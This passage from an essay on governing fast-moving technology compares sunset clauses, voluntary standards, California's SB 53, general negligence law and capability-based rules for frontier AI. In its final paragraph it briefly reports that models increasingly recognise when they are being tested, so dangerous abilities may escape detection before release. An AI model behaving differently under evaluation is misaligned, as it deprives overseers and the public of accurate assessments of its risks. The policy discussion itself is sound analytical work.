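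An expiry date seems to work better when the question behind a rule is small enough to answer before the rule expires. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) bans three compounds related to an ingredient of the kratom plant until August 2028, and researchers can realistically study three compounds in two years. An expiry date on an AI law also creates the risk that a deadlocked legislature could let a useful rule lapse without deciding to drop it.

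### Voluntary standards

Soft law bypasses the legislature. It includes guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards that nobody can enforce directly. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues for it in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). It is quick to change, it can apply across borders, and people can drop what doesn't work. Marchant notes that some people insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, and that the United States still had no such law.

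Marchant's own evidence is less encouraging. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes for AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for enforcing them. The successful ones usually had some indirect means of enforcement. For example, leading journals will not publish stem-cell research that breaks the field's standards. Marchant also expects voluntary rules to work less well when following them reduces profits, which is the situation of an AI company considering a delay.

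Law can make a voluntary promise harder to abandon. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has written and to publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. The state can fine a company for ignoring its own framework, but the company still decides what the framework says and can weaken it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. The rule keeps up with the technology fairly well because the company updates the details of its framework. A $1 million fine is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so most of the pressure has to come from publicity.

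### Would general law last longer?

*Law Proofing the Future*, by Gregory Dickinson, rejects most of these mechanisms. Dickinson argues that the law of negligence, contract and fraud lasts because it does not mention any technology. In Dickinson's view, legislators cannot gather enough scattered and changing information to write good technical rules, the largest companies help shape those rules, and agencies can revise them only slowly. Dickinson's example is a Mississippi law that requires social-media sites to check users' ages. Large platforms could afford to comply, but the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state.

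Dickinson and Frazier add that lawsuits bring out facts nobody could have predicted when a statute passed. They accept that courts are slow but think a slow court does less damage than a bad rule that stays in force for decades.

The Novichok case supports part of this argument. The most durable rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention is its most general one, and it needed no amendment when new weapons appeared. But governments negotiated that rule before anyone used a Novichok in Salisbury, so general rules do not have to come from judges deciding cases after someone has been harmed. The treaty also needed its detailed lists, because inspectors could not work from a general principle alone.

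Negligence law has a similar gap for AI. It gives companies a reason to be careful but doesn't require them to disclose a dangerous model before an accident. SB 53 does require this, and its revenue limit spares small developers the heaviest duties, which partly answers the worry about established firms. Dickinson and Frazier allow for narrow, temporary statutes where a risk is truly new and affects all of society. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether frontier AI already poses such a risk, and the incidents of 2026 make that easier to believe than it was when Dickinson and Frazier wrote.

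### Regulating what a model can do

Matthijs Maas, who compiled the catalogue of abandoned technologies, wants rules about what AI systems can do. He doubts that governments can usefully ban AI techniques, because the same technique has good and bad uses and rarely corresponds to one identifiable harm (*Architectures of Global AI Governance*, 2025, reviewed in Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect*, 2026). A rule about capabilities would stay valid when methods changed. For example, a rule covering any model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent would apply whether the ability came from a huge training run, long reasoning or clever software.

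Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, thinks Maas's book is too vague about who would act. By Chesterman's count, Maas writes "we" more than 400 times, but the states and companies that hold power over AI have different interests and may not want to use that power for a common purpose. Chesterman thinks the main thing missing from global AI governance is a set of red lines, particularly against AI that people could not control or contain. Such a red line is a rule about capability, so he and Maas agree more on what to regulate than on how to get it adopted.

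A more practical difficulty is measuring what a model can do. A chemist can identify a molecule in an afternoon, but Anthropic could not tell whether its models had crossed its own threshold for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go undetected before release. A rule based only on capability would also come too late for a danger that appears during training, whereas a regulator can ask for the planned compute before training begins.
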